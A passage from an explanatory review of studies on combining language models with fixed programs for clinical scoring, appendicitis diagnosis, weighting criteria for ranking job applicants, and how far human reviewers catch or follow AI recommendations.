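In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared the two approaches on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six clinical scores. These scores sort patients into categories instead of ranking them, but the work is divided between model and program in the same way. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, marked each fact in the notes as present, absent or unknown. A program then worked out which scores were still possible and asked a simulated clinician only for facts that could change the category.

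For instance, a HEART score of 0 to 3 means low risk for a patient with chest pain, and a score of 4 to 6 means moderate risk. If a patient has 2 points and a missing blood test is worth up to 2 more, the patient could be in either category, so the program prompts for the result. If the patient has 0 points, the test can't change the category, so the program doesn't prompt for it.

The same method would work for the four applicants. If A's CV didn't give availability, A's score could be anything from 0.58 to 0.78, and the employer would have to ask. If D's CV didn't give it, D's score could be at most 0.66, which is below both A's and B's scores, so D wouldn't get one of the two interviews whatever the answer.

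The competing system was Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model from September 2026, which read the notes and decided when to ask, calculate or answer. A third method in the table treats missing facts as normal. With unreliable answers, the simulated clinician couldn't answer 10% of questions and got 5% wrong. Accuracy counts a refusal to decide as an error.

| Method | Accuracy, reliable answers | Accuracy, unreliable answers | Decided too early, unreliable answers | Risk category too low, reliable answers |
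|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku extracts, program asks and decides | 99.4% | 87.0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Opus 5.5 does everything | 99.6% | 83.5% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Haiku extracts, missing facts count as normal | 91.2% | 88.0% | 38.7% | 8.5% |

With reliable answers, the first two methods were about equally accurate. With unreliable answers, the program did better and never decided before it had enough information. The third method seems to do well with unreliable answers only because it rarely asks anything, so it rarely reaches a question nobody can answer. Even with reliable answers, this method put about one patient in twelve in too low a risk category.

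Opus did better than the combination with Haiku on notes full of abbreviations and typing errors, with an accuracy of 99.8% against 98.6%. The combination reached 99.5% when an open model with 9 billion parameters replaced Haiku as the extractor, so most of the gap probably came from Haiku's extraction errors.

Opus could also run the score calculator, so the experiment compared a procedure controlled by a program with one controlled by a model, both with access to the formula. Another Claude model wrote the notes, which may have made them easier for Haiku to read. Real notes also leave out more information. Only 52% of 584 published case reports contained enough to determine the patient's category.

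*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (Bateni and Abdolali, 2026) reports a much larger difference in diagnosing appendicitis in children. Llama 3.1 8B extracted the facts, a program discarded impossible values, and a classifier trained on 580 earlier patients made the diagnosis. The classifier gives the same answer for the same data, though it isn't strictly a fixed rule because a computer learned it from past cases. The researchers tested the system on 202 other children from the same hospital and 301 from another.

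| System | Accuracy, same hospital | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy, other hospital | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama extracts, classifier decides | 85.1% | 2 | 28 | 80.7% | 15 | 43 |
| o3-pro alone | 75.2% | 7 | 43 | 72.4% | 67 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 alone | 74.8% | 17 | 34 | 70.8% | 78 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 69.3% | 36 | 26 | 70.4% | 76 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 66.3% | 21 | 47 | 70.8% | 57 | 31 |

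The combination was the most accurate at both hospitals and missed far fewer cases than the models in the table. But at the second hospital it raised a false alarm for 43 of the 71 children who didn't have appendicitis, while GPT-5.5 did so for 10. Since 230 of the 301 children had appendicitis, diagnosing it in every child would have been right 76% of the time, which is better than any of the language models alone and not much worse than the combination.

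The comparison also favoured the classifier, which had learned from hundreds of patients with known diagnoses while the language models had not. The classifier also used the length of the hospital stay, which isn't known at the time of diagnosis. The researchers generated the notes from tables, so they could also test the classifier on the original data. It was 89.5% accurate on that data at the first hospital, which suggests that using a model to read the notes lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

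In *NeSy-RAG* (2026), a language model alone was more accurate than the paper's system, which uses symbolic rules to answer questions and asks the user for missing facts. The best language model given the material directly got 69.9% of answers right, compared with 61.1% for the system. Two language models that looked up passages before answering got 42.8% and 53.7%. However, the system was much better at recognising when it needed more information, doing so in 61% of such cases, compared with 23% for the direct approach.

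Rewording a prompt has less predictable effects than editing a rule. *Confidently Wrong* also tested models on eligibility rules with exceptions inside exceptions. With a more detailed prompt, the number of eligible people wrongly refused fell from 7 to 4, but 20 ineligible people were wrongly accepted, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. The paper promotes its own rule engine, so there was an incentive to find such failures.

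### Who should set the weights?

A weighted score needs weights, and a model can suggest them. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, a paper from October 2026, argue that counting every criterion equally can reward the wrong answer. In their example, a reply that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. Their method derives weights from comparisons between criteria:

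1. Ask a model which of two criteria matters more, for every pair and in both orders.
2. If both answers favour the same criterion, record it as α times as important as the other, where α is a number chosen in advance. Otherwise, record the two as equal.
3. Put these ratios in a grid and calculate its principal eigenvector, a standard way to find one set of weights that fits all the ratios as a whole.
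4. If the ratios contradict one another too much, show the model its earlier answers and reasons, ask again, and keep the new answers if they are more consistent.

Suppose a model rates experience above both skills and availability in importance, and skills above availability. With α = 2, the ratios in the row for experience are 1, 2 and 2. For three criteria, multiplying the ratios in each row and taking the cube root gives the eigenvector, which is 1.59 for experience, 1 for skills and 0.63 for availability. Scaled to add up to 1, these values become the weights in the first row below.

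| α | Experience | Skills | Availability | Order of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.20 | B, A, D, C |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.14 | B, A, C, D |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 | A, C, B, D |

The first row matches what the employer wanted almost exactly, but only by luck, because the model's judgements are the same in all three rows and B still falls from first to third when α rises to 5. The model's judgements determine only which criteria matter more, while how much more depends on whoever chooses α.

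Yang and colleagues tested the method on six sets of paired chatbot replies, using GPT-4.1 to compare the criteria. Equal weights picked the better reply in 58.3% to 80.5% of pairs across the sets. Weights from pairwise comparisons raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points over equal weights, while weights the model gave directly as numbers changed it by less than one point in either direction. Accuracy was stable when α was 2 or more, although individual rankings can still change, as the example shows. The researchers chose α and the limit on contradictions separately for each set, which may make the gains look slightly larger than they would be on new data.

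*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent benefit from weighting once the criteria and the verdicts on them were fixed. It didn't test Yang and colleagues' pairwise method, but one scheme it did test, which gives less weight to overlapping criteria, was among the strongest competitors in their study. Both results fit Dawes's finding that equal weights do well on average. An employer would probably gain more from improving the criteria than from refining the weights.

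Weights can also come from data. In *Transforming User Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators* (2026), a model scores each criterion, and the criteria that best separate good cases from poor ones get more weight. This requires an outside signal of quality to define the two groups. If an employer used past promotions as that signal, and managers had mostly promoted people who worked late, availability would get a high weight whether or not it made anyone better at the job.

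People have to decide what a ranking is for, whether they use a language model or a fixed rule. A model's judgements may match people's preferences about chatbot replies, but that doesn't show how much a clinic should value availability. In housing, whether to prioritise the most vulnerable household or the one that would benefit most is a question of public policy. Yang and colleagues note that a model may lack the knowledge to judge importance in specialised fields such as healthcare, and suggest adding comparisons by experts.

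Roy and colleagues usefully distinguish applying a rule from changing it. Recognising that a CV meets a requirement is part of assessing the applicant, but waiving the requirement takes authority, as does setting weights. A model can draft the weights or identify criteria that overlap, but the people responsible for the decision should approve the weights, preferably before they see the applicants.

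### Do people catch the errors?

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 528 participants. Each saw a job description and five candidates: two white men, two Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and one unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When a simulated AI was severely biased, they picked the candidates it favored about 90% of the time. Wilson and colleagues write that even people who thought the advice was poor could be swayed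 by it.

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, tested the effect of written reasons more directly. They had 72 experts and 156 other volunteers screen 48 entries in a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with reasons. For subjective criteria, people followed the advice 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. For objective criteria, the reasons made no significant difference. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

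So the reasons persuaded people most where they were hardest to check. The entries had no known right answers, though, so following the advice wasn't necessarily a mistake. When screeners clicked around more before responding to a recommendation to reject an entry on objective grounds, they overruled it more often. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several other studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right.

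Explanations can also help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw the model's explanations got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers. They accepted 89.2% of its correct answers, and when it was wrong they still answered correctly 47.5% of the time. That was the highest recovery rate of the four kinds of help in the study, but it means they got more than half of those questions wrong.

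*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) is more encouraging. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit, and reviewers check whether the claim meets a list of requirements. People working with an AI assistant followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of them, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its wrong advice. People working alone did worse than the assistant on every requirement.

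The tasks may explain much of the difference. An LSAT question contains everything needed to check the reasoning, and a legal requirement is narrow enough to compare with a document. A paragraph about why B is the strongest applicant is harder to check because the reviewer has to reread all the CVs. Reviewers would probably catch more errors if they saw each requirement next to the sentence that supports it, but none of these experiments tested that with job applicants.

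Reviewers can also make a good ranking worse. Roy and colleagues cite research from 2018 in which employees left sooner when their managers had more often overridden hiring recommendations based on a test. An employer can test reviewers the way it would test an automated checker, by giving them a mix of planted errors and correct justifications to see whether they miss the errors or reject the correct justifications.
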